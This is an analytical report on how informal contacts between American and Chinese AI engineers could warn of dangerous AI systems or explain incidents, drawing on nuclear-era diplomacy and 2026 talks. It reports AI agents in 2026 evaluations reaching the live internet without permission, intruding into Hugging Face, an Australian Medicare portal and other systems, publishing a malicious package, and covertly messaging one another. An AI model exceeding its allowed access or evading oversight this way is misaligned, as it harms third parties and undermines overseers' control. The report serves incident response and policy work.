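# Informal technical channels between rival states' AI experts for early warning of dangerous systems

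## What an informal technical channel is and what it would have to do

An informal technical channel is regular contact between technical experts of rival states who do not speak for their governments, whether or not the governments know of it. For AI, the experts are the engineers and scientists who build or study the systems, and the rivals are mainly the United States and China. Some of these experts already know each other from conferences and private dialogues, and the proposal is that they could also use these contacts to pass on warnings. One expert would tell another that an AI system is behaving dangerously, or that an alarming event was an accident, and the news would reach people in government while they could still act on it. American nuclear scientists had similar contacts with Soviet and later Russian colleagues, and much of the argument about an AI version draws on that record.

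Suppose a company in California is testing an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal by taking many actions on its own. The agent's task is to break into a mock network, but someone has mistakenly left that network connected to the internet, and the agent gets into the control system of a port near Shanghai. By the next morning, the company's engineers have read the logs and know which instruction the agent was following and that nobody at the company chose the port. The port's security staff can see only a skilled intrusion from American addresses into a place that would matter in a war, so they report it to their superiors as an apparent American attack.

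The port case is invented, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both disclosed that their software broke into other companies' networks during tests (Biddle, 2026, *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*). EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November*, reports that an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. In the port case, the people with the facts that might calm the Chinese government work in an office in California and may not know anyone in China to call.

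### Kinds of contact

Diplomats call official talks between governments Track 1. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. At a summit in September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a standing dialogue on AI and a separate line for AI incidents, according to *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Economic officials from both countries had met in New York before the summit and discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* in Hürriyet Daily News. Because officials can commit their states, they tend to say little that their capitals have not cleared.

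A hotline is a standing line between governments for emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown both how slowly ordinary diplomacy moved. The Soviet embassy in Washington had been sending its cables home through a telegraph company's messenger, and the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, later recalled praying that the man would not stop to chat with a girl. Ruhl (2024) recounts Dobrynin's story in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, and dates the hotline between Washington and Beijing to 1998 and a second line, between the two militaries, to 2008.

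Track 2 means talks between private citizens, such as academics, company staff and former officials, on matters of state. The opening of Peter Jones's *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* (2015), a standard book on the practice, says the term "defies easy definition". Some writers define it by its purpose. Researchers at Princeton University use the definition of Joseph Montville, an American diplomat, for whom Track 2 is unofficial interaction that helps official leaders by exploring solutions without the demands of formal bargaining. The United States Institute of Peace's *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* also treats it as a complement to official work. For example, the National Committee on American Foreign Policy has run a dialogue across the Taiwan Strait since the missile crisis there in the mid-1990s. Participants may be close to their governments, but the others in the room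 understand them to speak in a personal capacity (Guest, Aird and Heide, *International AI safety dialogues*, 2023).

Practitioners call informal talks between experts Track 1.5 when serving officials join in a personal capacity. For example, an official from a foreign ministry's technology desk might attend a seminar of computer scientists and learn what the other side's scientists are afraid of, without committing the ministry to anything.

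Lab-to-lab cooperation is direct joint work between two states' national laboratories, run by scientists with their governments' authorisation. In the 1990s, for example, the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos and its Russian counterpart at Sarov did physics experiments together and worked on protecting nuclear material. Such cooperation is more official than Track 2 because it has ministry approval, and more technical because the participants work on a shared project.

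An informal technical channel overlaps with Track 2 and may well grow out of it. The two differ mainly in subject and timing. Track 2 meetings often deal with policy, a few times a year, and a professor of international relations may be the most useful person there. A warning channel needs people who can read an AI agent's logs and who can be reached at any hour. The AI safety dialogues that Guest and colleagues focus on partly meet this need, since most of the participants have a technical background in AI. Since no official takes part, either government can disown whatever the participants tell each other. This deniability probably makes people more willing to talk, but it also gives listeners less reason to rely on what they hear.

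### Two jobs

Ruhl was arguing for an official AI hotline, but the two emergencies he imagines are equally relevant to an informal channel, and each would require something different from it.

In one of them, a company in a third country has trained a very advanced AI system, and China learns that the system has begun accumulating resources on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems linked to critical infrastructure. The United States has not noticed. Behaviour like this, which a system's developers did not intend and cannot yet explain, is an anomaly. Here, China would need to tell the United States about a danger that it has not seen, and the message counts as an early warning if it arrives while the receiver can still act on it. Ruhl supposes that the two countries might have only minutes. Other cases would be slower. If a laboratory found that a common training method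 produced models that behaved well only while testers were looking, a colleague abroad who heard within a month could still go back and check.

In Ruhl's other emergency, an American autonomous weapon malfunctions in the South China Sea, or loses touch with the rest of its swarm, and the United States wants the Chinese military to know that nobody ordered what the weapon is doing. China can see the weapon but doesn't know why it is acting that way. The channel's job is to prevent crisis misperception, a state's false belief, during a crisis, about what happened or what its rival intends. Something similar happened in 2020, when American defence officials learned that the Chinese military seriously feared a surprise attack. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if an attack were coming.

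An AI system can also create the false belief. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to produce an intelligence report, which claimed without any basis that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to CNN's sources, whose account appears in The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, armed troops were planning to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air before anyone discovered the mistake. It is hard to see how a friendship between AI engineers could have helped, because the error was made inside an American command and settling the matter required knowing what was in the ship's hold.

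The port case is the better test, and it shows how much the two jobs differ. Someone who warns of an unseen danger is volunteering bad news, often about their own employer, and the listener can sometimes verify it by running the same test on a model in their own country. Someone who explains an intrusion is talking to people who already have evidence and a suspicion, and a state that had ordered the attack would offer the same explanation. The speaker also faces a deadline they do not control, because the port's report is already moving up through the Chinese security services.

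The same accident can require either job, depending on who notices it first. If the California engineers read their logs before the port's staff notice anything, their call is both a warning and an admission of responsibility. That gives them an obvious reason to fix the test and hope that nobody ever finds out.

### The five steps of a warning

A warning or explanation sent through an informal technical channel depends on five steps. Someone must notice the event, and someone must be allowed to discuss it. That person must know a counterpart on the other side, who must believe the message and then get it to decision-makers. If any step fails, the message does not get through.

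If each of the five steps succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the rest, about one warning in three would arrive (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). These figures are only illustrative, and the steps surely depend on each other. An engineer who has known a Chinese colleague for ten years is more likely to ask for permission to call, and the colleague is more likely to believe the call. This is perhaps the best argument for building contacts long before anyone needs them, since one long acquaintance improves the odds at several steps.

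In the port case, noticing is harder than it sounds. The engineers have to see that a test went wrong, and also work out that the machines their agent reached belong to a port in China and that someone there may be alarmed. Rivals can at least discuss methods for spotting hazardous behaviour. Guest and Williams (2024), in *Topics for track IIs*, looked for subjects that American and Chinese experts could discuss without revealing much, and included anomaly detection.

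Whether the caller has permission is a separate question. Guest and Williams worry about "unintended capabilities disclosure", in which information about a country's offensive or dual-use (both civilian and military) AI capabilities gets out against its government's wishes. They point out that a participant might disclose such information deliberately, believing that candour builds trust. A call about the port would unavoidably disclose it, because the call would tell a Chinese listener that an American company has an agent able to break into a port. The call may also put the caller's career at risk. Guest and colleagues warn that outsiders could see meetings between American and Chinese experts as improper dealings with an adversary, and that officials could take them for unauthorised attempts to influence foreign policy. Counterintelligence agencies, which try to stop foreign services from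 collecting a state's secrets or recruiting its people, would also notice an engineer's private line to Shanghai.

A known counterpart is someone whose name and working phone number an expert has, and with whom the expert shares some history. Guest and colleagues describe a tradeoff for organisers of dialogues but don't settle it. Changing the participants from one meeting to the next lets more people get to know each other, while inviting the same people back builds fewer but stronger relationships. Inviting the same people back looks better for emergencies, but that advantage is lost if the one person everybody knows changes jobs.

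Whether the caller is believed depends partly on what evidence they can show. The most convincing evidence about the port would be the agent's logs, which contain the times and instructions. But the logs also record how the agent got in, which is what the company's lawyers and the American government would least like to hand over. The evidence most likely to be believed is therefore also the hardest to get permission to share, and a channel that keeps secrets well may have little proof to offer. Personal trust can make up for some of the missing proof. Guest and colleagues sensibly caution that participants should understand the limits of each other's influence, so that nobody feels betrayed when a colleague's employer does the opposite of what the colleague said.

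The last step is to get the message to someone with authority. People who run unofficial dialogues have long had routines for this. The Middle East Dialogue, which the Middle East Institute in Washington organises, meets in the region two or three times a year, and three or four staff members regularly brief officials in the United States and abroad afterwards, according to an account that Carnegie Corporation of New York published. This routine works for ideas, which can wait for the next briefing. It was not designed for a scientist in Shanghai who has only hours to find the official reading the port's report and persuade that official to take seriously a phone call from the scientist's foreign acquaintance.

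### Who holds the knowledge

With nuclear weapons, the people who understood the technology worked for the state, directly or under contract, so a government that wanted an explanation could ask its own laboratories. Frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability of their time, come mostly from companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China. These companies own or rent the computers, employ the engineers and keep the logs, so they are usually the first to know when a model misbehaves. Their governments know what the companies report or what officials have the skill and legal power to find out. A 2023 American executive order required companies to notify the government of major training runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

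University professors train AI engineers, publish much of the open research on safety, and are free to travel and talk. But few universities can afford to train a frontier model, so academics will often hear of an anomaly second-hand. Staff at the American national laboratories know a great deal about secrecy, accidents and dealing with rivals, but less about recent events in AI companies' systems.

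Guest and colleagues judged that the Chinese government probably has more political influence over its companies and universities than the American government has over its own. Their chief example was the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a quasi-governmental organisation funded by the central and Beijing governments. In 2023 they counted it among the leading developers of frontier models and thought it arguably had no American equivalent. They expected these close ties to government to limit what Chinese participants could say and affect how foreigners interpreted it. The ties could also let a Chinese researcher with friends in a ministry get a message to the right official sooner than an American professor could. But an American who hears from that researcher has to wonder whether the researcher is speaking independently or for the ministry.

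## Why official crisis lines between Washington and Beijing leave a gap

AI experts in the United States and China would have little need for an informal channel if their governments could reliably reach each other in an emergency. The governments have a hotline and a separate military line, the Defense Telephone Link, and in September 2026 they agreed to add one for AI incidents. But China has left the older lines unused in several crises, and neither government has published rules for the new one.

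### How the existing lines performed

In May 1999, during NATO's bombing campaign in Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States called it a targeting mistake. The hotline between Washington and Beijing was about a year old, and an accident that looked like an attack was a good reason to use it. Calls on it went unanswered, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a paper by Elmgren and Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. President Clinton did not speak to President Jiang Zemin until a week after the bombing.

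Nobody answered the hotline in April 2001 either, after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan Island. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing at a Chinese airfield. Washington wanted to explain the collision and find out what had happened to its crew.

The military line did no better, as China left it dormant in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in early 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across US territory. Elmgren and Koh note that China did not formally suspend the line either time, but in their view it made the line effectively unusable by cancelling several related military dialogues after Pelosi's visit.

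A call on the line requires 48 hours' notice. Even if the Chinese military had been willing to talk, a Pentagon request made the morning after the port intrusion would have left the two sides waiting two days to speak. That delay is tolerable for generals arranging a conversation, but an AI agent, or a government that thought it was under attack, could do a great deal in that time.

Four episodes are a small sample, and people tend to remember the calls that failed. General Milley's reported assurance in 2020 did reach his Chinese counterpart. But China had no public grievance to respond to then, as it did in all four failures, including the one after the American bombing of its embassy. An American AI agent inside a Chinese port would create another such grievance.

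### Why China withholds contact

American officials tend to treat a hotline as safety equipment that should work however bad relations are. Chinese leaders seem to treat contact as part of the relationship itself, so talking as usual after an insult would suggest that the insult was tolerable. Elmgren and Koh interpret Beijing's silence in 2022 this way, as part of a broader signal of displeasure.

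According to Elmgren and Koh, China has sought concessions in return for joining earlier bilateral mechanisms, and American officials worry that it would do so again over AI. American officials who deal with the Chinese military also often repeat its objection that a reliable crisis line would make it safer for American ships and aircraft to operate close to China, and so might encourage them to do it. Chinese officials may also be reluctant to answer simply because they would have to say something, and few of them can speak for the state before its leaders have decided what happened.

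The seat-belt objection is weaker for AI, because a runaway system could hurt either country. Elmgren and Koh argue roughly the same, saying that if both governments see about the same risk, neither has a reason to use the line as leverage in other negotiations. They see signs that the two governments' views are converging. Anthropic released its Mythos model to only a limited group, and the episode seems to have pushed the Trump administration towards more oversight of frontier models. In China, President Xi has spoken of "technological loss of control", and the 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

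A shared fear of accidents gives both governments a reason to set up a crisis line, but less reason to answer it, because they may see an accident very differently once it has happened. If an American AI agent turned up in a Chinese port, Washington would be embarrassed, while Beijing would feel wronged and have the same reasons to stay silent that it had in 1999.

### Official AI talks from Geneva to Shenzhen

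The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans wanted to talk about the risks of advanced systems and raised China's misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation, led by the foreign ministry, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and wanted the United Nations to take the lead in governing the technology. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. But Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without another official AI dialogue.

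Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to start an official dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. Elmgren and Koh, writing soon afterwards, note that the participants described it differently. China's foreign ministry announced an intergovernmental dialogue, Trump mentioned "guardrails", and Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Bessent expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months. Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, reported for Reuters that Bessent would lead the September meeting, the first official one devoted only to AI in Trump's second term.

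Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York on 20 September. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides kept export controls on AI chips out of the proposal, and that Beijing had not said by the next day whether it accepted. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, called the exchanges candid and constructive in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

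Five days later the answer was yes. Late on the last day of Xi's state visit, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese government issued its own list of results the next day. The passages on AI differ in only a few words, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes them both.

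| | The White House | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Their status | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident line | A channel "for SI incidents" | A channel "for AI incidents" |

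"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said the two sides had agreed to use it (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese list keeps the ordinary term. The two governments probably mean the same thing. But AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything. No incident so far would qualify in that sense, so an official on duty would need to know which meaning applies.

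In their shared wording, both governments promise to "exchange views", which commits neither to any action, and both describe the incident channel as a future step. On 28 September, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China would keep up the dialogue but wanted the UN to remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). China had taken much the same position in Geneva.

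In a speech on 10 November at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to maintain human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*. He also described a direct way for either government to tell the other quickly about a serious incident involving its own models. EconoTimes pointed out a week later that China's summary of the September agreement mentions no checks before release.

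Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the United States announced tighter limits on Chinese access to advanced AI chips. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC they had discussed superintelligence and favoured "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". He also said he would not allow strong regulation, according to the same article.

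It isn't clear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and Xinhua mentioned neither the exchange nor the incident channel in its report of the Shenzhen meeting. By contrast, the new Board of Trade, which the leaders also agreed to in 2026, held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced the meeting and plans for a working group to follow, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Perhaps the presidents' own conversation counts as the AI exchange. If so, it settled little beyond their shared support for guardrails, which neither leader has defined. The two presidents were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

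### What the incident channel leaves undefined

Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which incidents call for a warning or how the recipient should respond. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article, a technical event could therefore look like an attack. Berkowitz also found it unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

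The port case shows why the reporting threshold is hard to set. If the rule covers only incidents that endanger lives or property, the Americans could reasonably decide that they have nothing to report, because the agent has entered the port's control system but moved nothing. For the Chinese, though, the danger comes from what the intrusion looks like. A lower threshold would cover the port incident, but it would also cover many small intrusions and failed tests, and Chinese officials might stop reading the notices.

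Bessent spoke of each government reporting incidents that involve its own models. If his description is exact, the arrangement would cover the port but not the first emergency Ruhl imagined, in which China notices a dangerous system from a third country before the United States does. Ruhl's other emergency, a malfunctioning American weapon in the South China Sea, is both an AI incident and a military one, and the two militaries have agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication. Chinese officials gave few details of that agreement, according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Neither side has explained which line would carry a call about such an incident.

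Nobody has said who will answer the crisis line. Bessent has led the American side so far, but his department's expertise is mainly in finance. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* traces many failures of cooperation to this kind of gap. It argues that unless agencies can evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise follow-up, a leaders' agreement yields "a channel rather than a process". It adds that the United States is especially exposed because so many senior officials leave when the administration changes.

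The receiver's duties are just as vague. A Chinese official who gets a notice about the port might acknowledge it, warn the port, ask for logs, file it without acting, or give it to newspapers as an American admission of fault. Unless the two governments agree which of these responses are acceptable, American lawyers will probably assume the worst and advise against sending anything.

### The IAPS design

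Elmgren and Koh's proposal predates the September agreement but is still the clearest account of what the line might look like. Their design responds to four reasons they think the existing lines fail on AI: the lines are too slow, their operators lack the expertise to judge an AI incident, the two countries lack shared definitions or procedures for one, and politics keeps interrupting the lines.

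The line would carry only technical facts about incidents that threaten both countries, such as malfunctions, thefts of a model by criminals, loss of control and unintended effects across borders. Neither side would use it to make accusations or argue about AI policy. It would be voluntary, so neither government would give anything up by joining. Staff on both sides would use it regularly for minor matters, because a line that people use every month is more likely to work in a crisis. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) make a similar case in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*.

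Civilian agencies would run the line, since military contacts seem more vulnerable to political shocks. On the American side, Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department, which has some experience from running the American end of the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. Technical help would come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that already tests models for the leading American companies. On the Chinese side, the foreign ministry could work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the main AI regulator, which has both technical staff and access to senior leaders. This arrangement is meant to get a notice to someone who understands it before it goes up the political hierarchy.

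The proposal would also sort uses of the line into three tiers that govern when and how each side uses it. The tiers draw on the distinction that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes between sharing information, reporting an incident and responding to one. The proposal uses "notification" instead of "reporting" because reporting sounds like a legal duty.

The proposal is sensible, but the port case suggests that its definition of an incident would exclude some of the events that most need explaining. Elmgren and Koh define an incident as a discrete event that endangers life or property and calls for an urgent, large-scale response. The port intrusion may not meet that test, although they also want the line to handle unintended cross-border effects. They would use other channels for clearly adversarial incidents attributed to a state. Chinese security officials would already have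 attributed the intrusion to the United States, so they might refuse to discuss it on this line.

IAPS followed up in September with a larger plan by Godek and Elmgren. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a standing dialogue that would agree on definitions, share routine information, set notification procedures and review incidents afterwards. The reviews would be useful because each government could learn how the other had interpreted the same event. Technical officials and industry representatives would sit in the dialogue's subgroups. The model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two militaries meet to discuss safety at sea. China cancelled those meetings after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, but the two militaries resumed them in 2024.

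### What private experts could add

Governments can share over an official line only what they know, and in the port case the company knows first. Elmgren and Koh concede that incident reporting is underdeveloped in both countries and that poor information at home could cause confusion. They would build the line anyway, because waiting for better reporting may take too long. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore who spoke to Lim and Kok, thought both countries could easily set up the proposed system but wondered whether they would use it well. Lim and Kok's article also lists the absence of private companies as a weakness. Until companies report promptly to their governments, an engineer's call may be the first news anyone in China gets.

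Engineers can also pass on news that is too uncertain for a government to send. An official notice is a statement by a state, so several departments will want to check it first. A researcher who has seen a model do something strange twice can ask a colleague abroad whether they have seen it too, without embarrassing a government if the answer is no. This is probably the most useful thing an informal channel could add, and it would work best for slow dangers, where a few weeks of comparing notes would do no harm.

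Private experts could also help with LaRoche's missing criteria. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the line would need designated contacts, a way of classifying incidents and emergency procedures, but that the two governments would not have to establish strategic trust first. Engineers from both countries could test a classification on incidents that are already public, such as the OpenAI model's entry into the Australian statistics service, and see where they disagree. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends that technical experts in government agencies meet often for this sort of work and keep it separate from bargaining over export controls. Private experts could start sooner because they need fewer clearances to meet.

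The engineers could not speak for a state, though. The California engineer can say what the agent's logs show and that nobody at the company chose the port. But the engineer does not know what American intelligence agencies were doing that night, and so cannot promise that they had no connection to the intrusion. Only the American government could give that assurance, and the Chinese government would have to decide whether to accept it. The engineer also cannot stop anything running outside the company's computers.

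It is also unclear whether private contacts would keep working when Beijing was angry enough to stop answering the hotline. A Chinese researcher at a state-funded institute might hesitate to take a call from an American engineer while the foreign ministry was refusing American calls. A call that did get through could still do damage if the engineer gave one time for the intrusion and the official notice a day later gave another, because Chinese officials would then have a reason to doubt both.

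## What AI engineers could notice and what they could tell a rival

Engineers can warn colleagues abroad only about problems that someone has noticed. In 2026 several American companies discovered that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' computers. Some of these intrusions took months to discover. The companies' accounts are the best evidence of what engineers could warn about and how soon.

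### What the companies noticed in 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download, announced that an AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. Its security staff had spotted and stopped the intrusion but could not tell whose model the system used. They thought that someone either had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules or was running a freely downloadable model that had none, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Both guesses assumed that someone was attacking the company, and it went to law enforcement.

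The intrusion came from agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test, which had reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers to look for answers to the test. OpenAI connected the two events on 20 July, a day after a security alert, and told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. For several days Hugging Face had evidence of an attack, while OpenAI, which could have explained it, did not know that its own agents were responsible. The port case is similar, except that Hugging Face had no reason to think OpenAI was preparing for war.

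In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents that were supposed to work alone leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). When the agents caused an outage on 4 July, about six weeks later, the company leaders who handled it still did not know about the messages that team had found. They had the damaged system rebuilt and let the tests resume, and within days the agents had gotten into Hugging Face's systems.

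Anthropic began searching its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found three similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes them to a misunderstanding with a contractor, which left the tests connected to the internet although Claude, Anthropic's model, was told in its prompts that they were not. In one case the model published a malicious software package, and 15 outside systems ran it before the package repository's security system removed it. Anthropic tried to contact the three affected organisations on 27 July, and the two it reached had noticed nothing. In August it found a fourth case, from January, that it had missed in its first search.

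The UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, also caught an American model misbehaving. On 4 August it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Meta and Google have confirmed that models they were testing also entered real companies' systems. All these developers are American, so their record is weak evidence of what a Chinese company would notice or publish.

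The clearest example of a company warning someone abroad is OpenAI's warning to an Australian government agency, which it handled badly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament. In the early hours of 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public.

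Staff there opened the email about a day and a half later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard of it nine days after the email arrived. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to tell his government and called the way it did so unacceptable (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). OpenAI apologised on 28 September. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), it promised to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

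| Case | Agent got in | Developer knew | Affected party told |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | About 10 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July (two reached) |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August | By September |

In most of these cases, the companies were slow to notice what had happened but told those affected soon after they understood it. The Medicare case is the exception, since OpenAI knew about the intrusion for at least four weeks before it wrote to anyone in Australia. It is also the only case in the table in which a company is known to have written directly to a foreign government's staff, though Anthropic did not name the organisations it contacted, so some may have been abroad.

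Anthropic's search shows how useful a short warning can be. Its staff checked whether Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off, as OpenAI's models had done. They didn't need to know how OpenAI's agents had got out. A developer in Beijing could have started the same search after reading the same announcement, and a colleague's private message a month earlier would have been more useful than the announcement.

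### What each kind of detail gives away

A warning can contain anything from the bare fact that something happened to a full account of how the company built the model. The table below lists the possible details, roughly from least to most sensitive.

| The message includes | The receiver gains | The sender gives away |
|---|---|---|
| That an incident occurred | A reason to search its own records | Embarrassment, and a hint that it has a capable agent |
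| Which outside systems were affected | A chance for their owners to inspect and repair them | An admission of responsibility |
| Signs by which others can recognise it | A way to match the message to something already seen | Details of its own computers and tests |
| The cause | A chance to fix the same fault at home | How it works, and where it is careless |
| The model's capability | A measure of the danger | How far ahead or behind it is |
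| The training method | The means to reproduce the behaviour and study it | Part of the recipe for the model |

Disclosing only that an incident occurred still reveals that the company has an agent capable of causing one. But American companies have now published reports of several such incidents, so a rival would probably learn little it did not already suspect from hearing about another.

Engineers can safely tell owners that their systems were affected, but giving the names to most other people is dangerous because it reveals which systems have weak security. OpenAI notifies affected organisations individually and has published anonymised summaries of what its agents did, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). One category is "agent spam", where agents post material on other people's websites that someone then has to clean up. An engineer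 in China could read the summaries and look for the same behaviour without learning which websites to attack.

Recognition signs include the times of an intrusion, the addresses it came from and any odd text the agents left behind. They are very useful in a crisis because the port's staff can use them to check that the confession matches the intrusion. But a hostile intelligence service could copy them to disguise a real attack as a repeat of the accident. The sender should therefore give the exact signs only to the people whose systems were hit, and give everyone else a general description.

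How much a company loses by explaining a fault depends on the cause. A company that left a test connected to the internet risks little more than embarrassment by admitting it. A fault that came from training is harder to describe safely, but OpenAI did so in its August report. The company believes that the agents' unauthorised messaging began as a spillover from training other agents to work in teams. Other developers can check their own training for the same problem, but the explanation gives them far too little to build the model.

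Governments most want to keep their AI capabilities secret. Guest and Williams give three ways in which revealing them could hurt a country. Rivals could learn which strengths to counter and which weaknesses to attack, and they might act more boldly if they were more certain of what they faced. But governments have sometimes calmed a rivalry by deliberately revealing their capabilities. It is also unclear whether disclosure speeds up a race to build more powerful AI. Guest and Williams cite two formal models with different results. More disclosure increases the danger in one model, but in the other it does so only when a small lead in performance makes a large difference to who wins.

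An engineer should almost never send a rival the training method. Some safety techniques also make a model more useful. Guest and Williams give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers, which makes it easier to steer. A warning that included such a method would also help the rival build a better model.

### Which joint safety work is less risky

Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) asked a broader version of the same question in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They considered four dangers in each of four kinds of joint work. Cooperation might advance the most powerful AI systems everywhere, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

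Shared protocols (written procedures and standards) seemed fairly safe because they mostly set down what both sides already know. Research on verification, the technical means of checking a claim about an AI system, also seemed fairly safe. For instance, a method for confirming how much computing power a training run used need not make anyone's model better. But inspectors in a data centre might notice how it is guarded, and a dishonest partner could build a way to fake compliance into the verification tools. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw.

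They rated shared infrastructure and joint evaluations as harder. Computers and software built for safety research can serve other purposes. To find the worst a model can do, evaluators need techniques for drawing out its best performance, and a rival could use those techniques directly. Tests of hacking ability can also involve national secrets, whereas tests for false or biased answers reveal much less.

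Bucknall and colleagues based these ratings on reasoning about each area, without counting actual leaks, and did not weigh the benefits. They do not advise rivals to avoid the harder areas altogether. Their division is useful for planning warnings because it lists standards for AI incidents under protocols. Rivals' experts could agree on which incidents to report, what information to share and who should receive it. Sharing the content of a real warning is often riskier than agreeing on its format, since a report on the port would describe what an agent did in a test of hacking ability.

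A nuclear precedent in the same paper shows that rivals can sometimes share safety information at little risk. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. According to EconoTimes, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution has suggested that AI cooperation could start in a similar way, with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal no sensitive details. He also warned that distrust between the governments could hinder these exchanges.

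### A sample warning

In the port case, the California engineer might send a message like this one to a colleague in Shanghai:

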